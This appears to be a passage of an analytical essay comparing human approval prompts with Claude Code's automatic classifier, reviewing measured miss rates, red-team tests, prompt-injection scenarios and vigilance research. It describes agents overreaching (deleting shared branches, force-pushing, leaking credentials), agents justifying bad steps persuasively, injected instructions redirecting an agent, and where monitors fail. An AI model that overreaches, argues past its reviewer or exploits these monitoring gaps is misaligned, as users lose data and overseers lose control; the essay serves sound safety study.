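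Microsoft's system has had the same problem when it relies on people to refuse requests. In an MFA fatigue attack, a thief with a stolen password triggers repeated sign-in requests, hoping that the employee will eventually tap "approve". To help prevent this, Microsoft shows a number on the sign-in screen that the user must enter in the phone app. An employee who isn't signing in doesn't see the number, so they can't approve the request by reflex. It is hard to design an equivalent for agent prompts, because the developer did start the session and can see everything on the screen.

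Account defaults and approval prompts also differ in how often they interrupt people. Microsoft challenges ordinary employees only occasionally, and it advises administrators to use separate accounts for everyday work so that they face fewer challenges. A developer who keeps approval prompts on may answer dozens in an afternoon. People usually keep a default because that takes less effort than changing it, but approval prompts take effort at every new command, which gives developers a reason to turn them off.

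Developers also get many more chances to abandon the default. Most experiments on defaults involve a single choice, such as joining a retirement plan, whereas Claude Code's prompts can offer "don't ask again" each time they appear. Some users may see that offer as a sign that Anthropic considers the option reasonable. Finally, developers who tire of prompts can usually turn them off themselves, while an employee frustrated by sign-in challenges needs an administrator's role to disable Microsoft's security defaults.

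Given these differences, Microsoft's 94 percent figure is a poor predictor of how many people will keep approval prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

The argument about inexperienced users also works less well for prompts than for multifactor authentication, which protects novices and experts in the same way. Someone who has never opened a settings page probably can't tell what `cargo build` will run either, so the people most likely to keep the prompts may be the least able to use them.

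A default sandbox like the one in Codex is much closer to Microsoft's package, because it doesn't depend on the user's judgment either. But users may disable it when it blocks legitimate work. Microsoft reduced that problem by starting with organizations whose existing software was compatible with the new rules. Agent makers would find this harder, because the same developer may need network access for one project and not for the next.

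### Auto mode as the new default

Changing a default also changes the setting for users who never chose one. When Anthropic switched the default to auto mode in August, it simply notified users on the affected plans who had never chosen a permission mode. In October, it announced the same change for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) says he switched to auto mode by choice two months earlier, but he sees the new default as different because it "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". He describes auto mode as an attempt to restore a safeguard that people will leave on. That seems plausible, since auto mode removes most of the interruptions that led people to abandon prompts. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for auto mode's extra computation, in line with CISA's view that customers shouldn't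 have to pay more for security.

For a user who approved everything, the change adds a check where there was effectively none. Vonk points out that a user who reviewed every command loses something. Anthropic did not change settings that users had explicitly pinned, but a careful reviewer who was happy with the old default had no reason to pin it, so their settings look the same as those of someone who never thought about permissions.

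If a vendor chooses a bad default, the people who most need protection are the least likely to change it. Mrkva and colleagues found that harmful preselected options also influenced people with little relevant knowledge. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers rely on. Under the old default, Claude Code paused and asked before most such changes. Now users have to know about that advice and switch modes themselves.

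## The case for replacing the prompt with an automatic check

People who favor an automatic check agree with the critics that users stop reading prompts, and with the defenders of defaults that most users need protection they don't have to set up. They would therefore leave a safeguard on by default but have a second model, instead of the user, decide whether a risky action goes ahead. In the earlier formula, the default keeps coverage high, and the catch rate no longer depends on how tired the user is.

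Researchers have studied Claude Code's auto mode more closely than any other check of this kind. Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code offer similar reviewers.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", the parallel versions of the code that a team leaves behind after finishing a feature. The agent first searches the project and reads some files, which auto mode allows without review because these steps change nothing. Auto mode also lets the agent edit files inside the project without review, because developers can inspect the edits through version control and reviewing each one would slow down routine coding.

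The user's own rules still apply before the review. A narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, lets that command skip the review, but auto mode suspends broad allow rules.

Most other actions go to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. These include shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and tasks that the agent hands to other agents. The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, under instructions to err toward blocking. If it passes the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the classifier rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding.

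In the example, the agent might find old branches on the team's shared server and try to delete them. Anthropic gives this as a case that auto mode should block, because the deletion is hard to reverse and the user may have meant only their local branches. A few of the classifier's rules, such as the one against sending private data to outsiders, apply whatever the user wants, but most allow an action that the user has specifically described. Under Anthropic's published rules, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

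After blocking an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, it goes back to asking the user, or stops if the run is automated and there is no user to ask. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

Users may still approve many overreaching actions when a model picks out the suspicious ones and leaves the decision to them. Yan (2026) tested this arrangement in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry, who approved 46 percent of the overreaching actions that the model passed to them.

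### Why the reviewer doesn't receive the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code removes all of the agent's explanations because Anthropic wants the classifier to judge each action without reading the agent's argument for it. An agent trying to finish a task can produce a convincing justification for a bad step, such as writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion.

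Claude Code also removes the results of the agent's actions, such as text from web pages, because attackers can plant instructions there. A separate filter scans that text before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. The classifier did worse on a set of real overreaching actions when it was also given the agent's messages and results. When Anthropic withheld those and the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

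Under this restriction, if an agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since relaxed the restriction slightly. For example, the classifier now receives the project's current version-control status before a command that could discard unsaved work.

### What Anthropic measured in March 2026

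In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning pass | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

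The reasoning pass makes the system usable by cutting wrongful blocks from about one action in 12 to one in 250. But it also clears some dangerous actions that the filter had flagged. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence as consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push.

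The 17 percent figure is imprecise because it corresponds to only about nine misses in 52 cases. A standard way to express the uncertainty is to find every true miss rate *p* that fits the observed rate of 17.3 percent to within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.173 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 52)

Solving this gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent, so the classifier may miss anywhere from one overreaching action in 11 to nearly one in three.

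That calculation treats the 52 cases as a random sample, which they weren't. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. Overreach that nobody noticed isn't in the sample, and the classifier may handle it better or worse.

### What Anthropic reported in August 2026

Anthropic published a comparison of manual approval and auto mode in real use when it made auto mode the default. The comparison covered sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, and included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of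 the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

These rates cover only flagged sessions, so the rates for all sessions also depend on how often the safety systems flag each mode. Suppose developers run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flag 1,000 of the manual ones. At 6.3 percent, 63 of those contain serious harm. If the systems also flag 1,000 auto mode sessions, 24 of those do, at 2.4 percent. If they flag 3,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those run longer and contain more commands, 72 do. Leaving aside harm in sessions that the systems never flagged, auto mode has less serious harm only if they flag its sessions less than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic's post doesn't give the flagging rates.

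Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in those months. Developers working on live systems may have kept manual approval because the stakes were high, which would raise the manual figure even if the prompts worked well. The comparison is therefore only mild evidence for auto mode, and it can't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier for two weeks. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic about some that succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested the classifier, including on attacks Anthropic had not seen. On those, the classifier caught about half of the ones it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of the ones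 it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

The result on unseen attacks is good evidence that the improvement was real. The 7 percent figure makes performance look slightly better than it is, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied while making its changes. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as the miss rate in ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything it expects Claude to do unprompted.

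### The seller's own evidence

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people let it run for longer. The August post with the safety data also advertises that business teams using auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests, which are sets of changes submitted for review. Anthropic reported the miss rates, and Apollo Research worked as its contractor. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) contains no figures and covers general lessons, such as how hard it is to define when a user has authorized something.

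Trajectory Labs, another firm Anthropic had hired, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Willison, who had predicted that coding agents would suffer a security failure in 2026 comparable to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

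The test also provides little evidence about auto mode. In bypass mode, only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded against the same generation of models, so there was almost nothing left for auto mode to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and 6 percent with Codex's automatic reviewer. But the reviewer setting normally keeps the sandbox on too, so the sandbox may account for some of the drop.

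To its credit, Anthropic published a 17 percent miss rate for its own product when it could have reported only the more flattering 5.7 percent on artificial data leaks. Tests by outside researchers produced less favorable results.

### People who already review carefully

Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and said it was meant for people who would otherwise bypass the prompts. Five months later, the company made auto mode the default for many users in both groups.

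On the March figures, the classifier stops about 83 percent of overreaching actions, so a user who would refuse more than that is better protected by reviewing by hand. Anthropic collected some of the 52 cases because an employee had refused the action, so they can't be used to estimate how many users are that careful. In its later experiment, 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. If people behave similarly at work, few users would lose protection by switching to the automatic check.

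Careful users can also combine the prompt with the automatic check. For example, an "ask" rule for `git push` brings back the prompt before code leaves the machine, while the classifier handles everything else.

### Requests that leave the limits unstated

The most serious independent criticism concerns vague instructions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, 128 tasks in which a user asks an agent to cancel old jobs on a shared cluster, restart failing services, or delete stale branches or stored files. The goal is clear, but the request often doesn't specify the exact targets. An answer key specifies what the agent may change.

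In April 2026, Claude Code attempted 253 changes during these tasks, and 142 of them went beyond the answer key. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, or 81 percent. Of those, 51 were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. That exemption makes sense for source code but is riskier when a project's files control running systems.

The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review. It blocked 27 of 91 unsafe actions (30 percent) and 22 of 69 safe ones (32 percent), so on these tasks it was no better than chance at telling them apart. Agents completed 33 percent of the tasks safely in auto mode and 30 percent in bypass mode.

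Ji and colleagues stress that their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases came from everyday work. They also tested only one model, on artificial tasks. But two of their task types closely resemble Anthropic's own examples of what auto mode should block: deleting branches after a vague request, and canceling a job that is only the closest match to what the user said. Auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unsafe actions in the branch tasks and 17 of 32 in the job tasks.

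Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test in November with newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

| Test | Checker | Out-of-scope actions it allowed | Permitted actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, April | Claude Code | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| Yang and colleagues, November | Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
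| Yang and colleagues, November | Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Yang and colleagues, November | Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

All three checkers allowed most of the out-of-scope actions they reviewed, and switching to stronger models didn't reliably help. These rows can't be used to rank the products, because each checker reviewed the actions of its own agent.

Yang and colleagues also found that the checkers allowed out-of-scope actions largely because the rules were unstated. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the user never mentioned this, and the checker let the agent delete a colleague's. When the researchers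 added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers allowed 8 to 26 percent of those 132 actions, down from 67 to 92 percent. They also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

A checker can hardly enforce a limit that nobody has mentioned. The user knows whose files are whose, which supports Wang and colleagues' view that some decisions need a person. But users could supply that knowledge once, in the request, instead of answering a prompt for every command. In practice they would probably leave gaps, whereas Yang and colleagues took their rules from the answer key.

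An agent could also ask the user when a request is unclear, but auto mode encourages it to keep working without stopping to ask.

### Effects that the command doesn't show

Replacing the user with a model doesn't solve the `cargo build` problem, since its text looks just as harmless to a model. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested several automatic reviewers on 682 coding tasks with a hidden danger, such as leaking a password. Agents caused harm in 19.7 percent of the tasks when there was no approval step and in 14.8 percent in auto mode. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a Chinese model as the agent, so neither figure describes the product as Anthropic ships it. The runs without approval also used a different harness, which may account for part of the gap.

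Caper, a system built by Wu, Chen and colleagues, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It records what the command did, such as which files it changed or which credentials it read, and gives a model a short report. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the workspace to its earlier state. When the researchers replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, keeping the same agent and reviewing model, the rate of harm fell from 14.8 to 10 percent. On a second set of tasks, which hid the damage inside tools that the user had asked the agent to run, the rate fell from 63 to 7 percent, and Caper blocked only 2 percent of matching harmless tasks.

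That is good evidence that an automatic check can do much better by examining a command's effects. But Caper can only undo changes inside the isolated copy. It can't recall an email or reverse a deletion on a remote server, so commands that need real network access are harder to test this way.

### Whether people will leave the check on

Users can turn off auto mode as well. They can return to manual approval with one keypress during a session, and bypass mode is still available. They can also keep auto mode on but replace its built-in rules with looser ones, although employers can set some limits that users can't change.

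Supporters expect fewer people to switch off an automatic check, because it rarely interrupts them and so is far less annoying than a prompt for every unfamiliar command. At the March error rate, auto mode wrongly blocks one action in 250, and the agent usually finds another approach without involving the user. At the payroll company Gusto, which adopted auto mode to stop engineers from bypassing all permission checks, about 10 percent of sessions include a block of any kind.

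But some users are interrupted more than others. Claude Code's classifier blocked about a third of the permitted actions it reviewed in both AmPermBench tests, which involve the everyday work of people who run live systems. These users have the most to lose if an agent makes a mistake, and they may have the strongest reason to switch the check off.

Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode in June, but that was before the default changed, so the figure doesn't show the effect of the change. Users who had made bypass mode their default kept it, though Claude Code may show them a one-time offer to switch.

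Suppose a quarter of dangerous actions still happen in bypass mode. If the classifier stops 83 percent of the rest, as in Anthropic's March test, it prevents 62 percent of all dangerous actions. If it stops only 30 percent, as it did in April on AmPermBench, it prevents 22 percent, and persuading every remaining user to turn it on would raise that only to 30 percent.

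## Whether people stop dangerous actions when a prompt asks them

An approval prompt protects users only if they refuse the dangerous requests, and the approval rate doesn't measure that. Anthropic reports a 97 percent approval rate for Claude Code, up from the 93 percent that Salerno and colleagues quote from the company's March 2026 account. Anthropic takes a rate that high as a sign that many people click through by reflex, which may well be true, but the rate alone isn't enough to show it.

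### What an approval rate can't show

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 prompts, 5 of them for dangerous actions. A perfect reviewer refuses those 5 and approves the rest, for an approval rate of 99.5 percent. Another reviewer approves all 5 dangerous actions but refuses 30 harmless ones because she dislikes the agent's approach. Her approval rate is 97 percent, which makes her look more careful than the perfect reviewer.

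More generally, let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *r* the catch rate, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that a user refuses. Then:

approval rate = 1 − *f* × (1 − *d*) − *r* × *d*

If *d* is 0.005, raising the catch rate from zero to 100 percent lowers the approval rate by only half a percentage point. An approval rate of 97 percent is therefore compatible with any catch rate, as long as users refuse between 2.5 and 3 percent of harmless prompts. The rise from 93 to 97 percent could have happened because users became less attentive or because the agent now proposes fewer actions they dislike.

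People often intervene for reasons other than danger. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, 65 percent said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54 percent said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34 percent cited risky or destructive commands. Developers presumably refuse prompts for similar reasons.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, so they clearly don't approve every plan they see. But a plan probably contains more that a user would want to change than a request to run `npm test` does. The formula applies here too, so the 39 percent doesn't measure whether users catch the dangerous plans.

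To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous, and the simplest way is to plant them.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic compared auto mode with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's answer.

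With a sample this large, the margin of error on the testers' 13.6 percent catch rate is only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also reports how often they disagreed with auto mode, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. These figures are enough for a full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

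The testers mostly refused commands that auto mode also blocked. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it allowed; they would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. At this level of attention, adding a human check to the automatic one provides very little extra protection.

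Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. That looks like approval fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't explain in its post how the researchers chose when to swap the prompt. If they didn't choose at random, some of the decline could come from a change in who was being tested, since people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

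Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures, because about 83 percent of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, since the testers were working in someone else's test environment, where deleting a folder harms nobody. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 percent of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic also sells the alternative that performed so well in this test.

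### Seven unrequested actions in a simulated day

Yan got a much more encouraging result in August 2026. In one of that experiment's three groups, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each action of a simulated assistant as it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for these tasks and 7 were overreach. Participants blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach and approved 94.1 percent of the necessary actions. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, about eight seconds each.

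| Unrequested action | Participants who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 of 34 (21%) |

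The airport call lowers the average considerably. Without it, participants blocked 68 percent of the overreach. But about a third of them let the assistant read their private messages, which the task didn't require.

The design probably made participants more alert than they would be at home. Before the simulated day, they answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. Five of these described actions the user hadn't asked for, such as buying an optional extra, deleting an old record or reading private messages. These questions covered every kind of overreach in the experiment except the airport call. Nearly everyone approved that call, but the missing preview may not be the reason, because the call was also the most harmless of the seven overreaches. Yan also told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant",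 and they had no other work to do.

### How much the gap matters

The protection that prompts provide depends heavily on which of these two catch rates applies. If prompts cover 60 percent of dangerous actions, people would stop about 8 percent of all dangerous actions at a catch rate of 13.6 percent, and about 36 percent at a catch rate of 59.6 percent.

A third experiment falls in between. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to review requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, which only briefly described the action, stopped 45 percent of the forbidden requests.

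| | Anthropic | Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Yan, every action reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid testers | 20 volunteers | 34 people outside software |
| Main activity | Coding | Reviewing requests | Supervising an assistant |
| Bad requests per person | 1 in a whole session | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| What people judged | A coding agent's command | A short description of an action | A plain sentence |
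| Definition of a bad request | Clearly dangerous | Broke a stated restriction | Went beyond the task |
| Share stopped | 13.6% | 45% | 59.6% |

The studies differ in so many ways that the results alone can't show which difference matters most. Research on other kinds of vigilance offers some clues.

### Rare dangers are easier to miss

People searching for something rare often miss it when it appears. *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, by Wolfe and colleagues, is the classic demonstration. Participants missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the same tendency in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

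Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute most of the extra misses to a change in people's threshold for reporting a target. To separate that threshold from the ability to recognize a target, psychologists use signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function *z* converts each share to a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

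sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity measures how well a reviewer can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, and the criterion measures how reluctant they are to refuse. A reviewer who expects every request to be harmless may need a lot of evidence before refusing, and so miss more dangerous requests even if their sensitivity hasn't changed.

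Yan's participants refused 59.6 percent of the overreach and 5.9 percent of the necessary actions. Treated as a single reviewer, they had a sensitivity (ability to tell the two apart) of about 1.8. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous requests. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.8 who refused that few would refuse about 1 in 540 harmless requests. If the testers refused harmless commands that rarely, a greater reluctance to refuse could alone explain the gap. If they refused 3 in 100, their sensitivity was only about 0.8, and they were also much worse than Yan's participants at recognizing danger. Anthropic's post doesn't give the testers' refusal rate for harmless commands, which would help a lot in working out how to fix the problem.

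Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people became reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after each decision whether they had been right. Without feedback, this reluctance shrank or disappeared, and in some sorting tasks people began to put borderline cases in the rare category. Approval prompts give lopsided feedback, because developers constantly see harmless commands work, which confirms that approving was right, but may never notice a stolen password.

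In email, too, attackers seem to have the advantage when attacks are infrequent, according to the review *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*. The review describes an experiment in which Sawyer and Hancock tested this by varying the share of malicious messages from 20 percent down to 1 percent.

Yan's data suggest that the share of bad requests doesn't always affect how often people approve them. In the group where a model screened the actions first, it approved 8 necessary ones by itself and passed the other 10 to participants, including all 7 cases of overreach. This raised overreach from 39 percent of the prompts to 70 percent, but participants still approved 46 percent of it, compared with 40 percent among the people who reviewed everything. Overreach was common in both groups, though, so the comparison provides little evidence about a developer who might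 see one dangerous command in a month.

People can get better at finding rare targets when extra ones are planted. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among L shapes. The T appeared in only 10 percent of the 250 ordinary displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Airports already use a similar system, Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage, notifies screeners when they have spotted one, and tracks each screener's performance.

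An agent company could plant fake dangerous prompts in the same way, which would also measure how often each user catches them. But Becker and colleagues found that planted targets mainly drew people's eyes toward similar-looking items. A developer who has practiced on planted `rm -rf` commands might get better at spotting deletions but not a stolen login key. The fakes would also give users more prompts to review.

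### Repetition and self-reported care

Habituation is the weakening of a response through repetition. Unlike the effect of rarity, it can make people stop noticing a warning even if the warning is right every time. Hossain and colleagues cite *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell's field experiment on consent dialogs, as evidence that people accept dialogs without much thought when they resemble familiar boilerplate. Both habituation and rarity could have affected Anthropic's testers, since anyone who had answered 50 prompts had also seen 50 harmless commands in a row.

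In the October 2026 survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6 percent of 107 practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers think the true share is probably higher. One developer they interviewed had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar things, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

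In the same survey, 70.1 percent said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully. Some respondents evidently think close attention doesn't require reading everything carefully. They may use shortcuts, since 31.8 percent said they check which file a request names and 25.2 percent said they focus on the command or title. Those shortcuts would work for a request to delete the home directory but not for a build command that runs a malicious script.

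These answers don't contradict Anthropic's 13.6 percent figure, because people can read a command carefully and still not understand it. So even if half of a company's developers say they read its prompts, the company can't safely assume the prompts work.

Repetition within a session probably explains only a small part of the gap between the experiments. Testers' catch rate was 17 percent early in the session, already more than 40 percentage points below that of Yan's participants, and fell by about 12 points as they saw more prompts. Habits from earlier work may explain more. Many professional testers have presumably clicked through thousands of dialogs, while supervising an agent was probably new to most of Yan's participants.

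Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires as requests mount up. Sending the simulated reviewer more requests helped at first and then did harm. The simulation used no human reviewers, and Turan proposes a study to measure how real people's reviewing changes with the load. Anthropic's two figures, for early prompts and for those after the fiftieth, provide some evidence, but they don't show where the decline begins or whether a break restores attention.

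### What the prompt tells people

Yan's participants read sentences such as "Read your private messages", which anyone can understand well enough to know whether they want it to happen. A coding agent usually displays a command instead. Zhong and colleagues link 31 of their 290 reports of file damage to prompts that showed commands but not their effects on files.

Hossain and colleagues directly tested whether better information helps reviewers. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Misled by instructions hidden in a supplier's note, the agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and asks to send that instead. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a reviewer who sees only the final request cannot tell that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

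Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the prompt. Volunteers stopped 45 percent of the forbidden requests when the prompt gave only a short description of the action, and 57 percent when it also gave the exact details. They stopped 68 percent when the prompt added the user's original restriction and a log of the agent's earlier steps. They stopped 76 percent with the last version, which contained the same facts as the log but stated the consequence in plain language, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

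Most of the improvement came from providing the information. Also stating the consequence added an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this benefit is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 3.8-point decline to a 19.7-point improvement. Volunteers also became somewhat more willing to refuse in general. They turned down 14 percent of legitimate requests with the most informative prompt, compared with 8 percent with the simplest.

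People also took longer to answer the better prompts, with a median of 33 seconds when the prompt stated the consequence and 16 seconds when it used the short description. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27, and might soon stop reading them. More informative prompts would therefore work best if agents asked much less often.

Research on browser warnings also suggests that people don't ignore every security message. Hossain and colleagues summarize *Alice in Warningland* (2013), a large-scale study by Akhawe and Felt, as showing that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design. People should therefore be cautious about treating 13.6 percent, the catch rate for one product's prompts in one setting, as the rate for approval prompts in general. The comparison with browsers is limited, though, because a browser can reserve its warnings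 for pages already flagged as suspicious, while an agent that requests approval for every unfamiliar command mostly asks about harmless ones.

### Stakes, attention and the meaning of "dangerous"

People might take more care when they have something to lose. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* offers some support, since people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31 percent of respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

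However, high stakes didn't guarantee careful approval in a survey by Wu and colleagues. The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven types of action. They may have been under more pressure or had other protections in place.

Differences in stakes also don't explain the gap between the two experiments well, because neither put anything real at risk. Yan's participants refused most of the overreach even though the bank accounts they were protecting were imaginary. Because the stakes were low, both figures may understate how careful people would be with their own files and money.

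Attention is a more promising explanation. Yan's participants only had to judge the assistant's actions, while Anthropic's testers were also trying to complete a coding task. Research on automation has found that people monitor automated systems less closely when they are busy with something else. Developers who use coding agents usually have other work to do at the same time, which is one reason to think Anthropic's experiment is closer to their situation.

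The experiments also defined bad actions differently. Anthropic planted commands it considered clearly dangerous, while Yan counted anything outside the assigned task, including a helpful phone call. A participant who approved the $12 travel insurance may have wanted it, and in real life approving it would have authorized the purchase. Some of the misses in Yan's study may therefore not have been mistakes, and people might stop more than 60 percent of the actions they would regret.

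Coding commands raise a similar difficulty. Turan used language models in place of human reviewers to judge 125 coding-agent actions, and the models agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If human experts disagree as much, a catch rate will depend partly on whose judgment the researchers use.

What the prompt tells people has the best direct evidence of these explanations, because Hossain and colleagues compared four prompts on the same scenarios and found a difference of 31 percentage points. Rarity has strong support from other fields, where it has raised the share of targets that people miss by 20 to 30 points. Together, these effects could account for the 46-point gap between Anthropic's result and Yan's, though nobody has shown that they add up. For shell commands in an ordinary coding session, the true catch rate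 is probably closer to 14 percent than to 60 percent, because the commands are hard to read, the dangerous ones are rare and the developer is busy. For plain questions about money or private messages, it could be much higher.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would give all participants the same coding task and the same critical prompt, such as a request to approve a command that uploads a login key. A panel of experts would agree in advance that the command was dangerous. The researchers would randomly vary three things. The earlier prompts would be either all harmless or half dangerous. The critical prompt would show either the command alone or the command with a plain statement of its effects. Participants would either keep a bonus whatever they did or lose it if they approved something harmful.

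That makes eight groups. With about 130 people in each, the researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 14 and 28 percent in any two groups. Anthropic's 1,053 testers would have been enough. The researchers could also measure fatigue by randomly assigning testers to see the critical prompt either tenth or sixtieth, which would avoid confusing fatigue with differences between fast and slow clickers. They would also need to record refusals of harmless commands, to distinguish better judgment from a greater willingness to refuse.

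If people stopped a larger share of dangerous actions mainly when dangerous prompts were common, they could evidently recognize danger but weren't looking for it, and agents should ask less often or plant test prompts. If the share rose mainly because the prompts stated an action's effects plainly, companies should rewrite their prompts. If it rose mainly because of the bonus, laboratory studies would be underestimating how well people protect their own machines.

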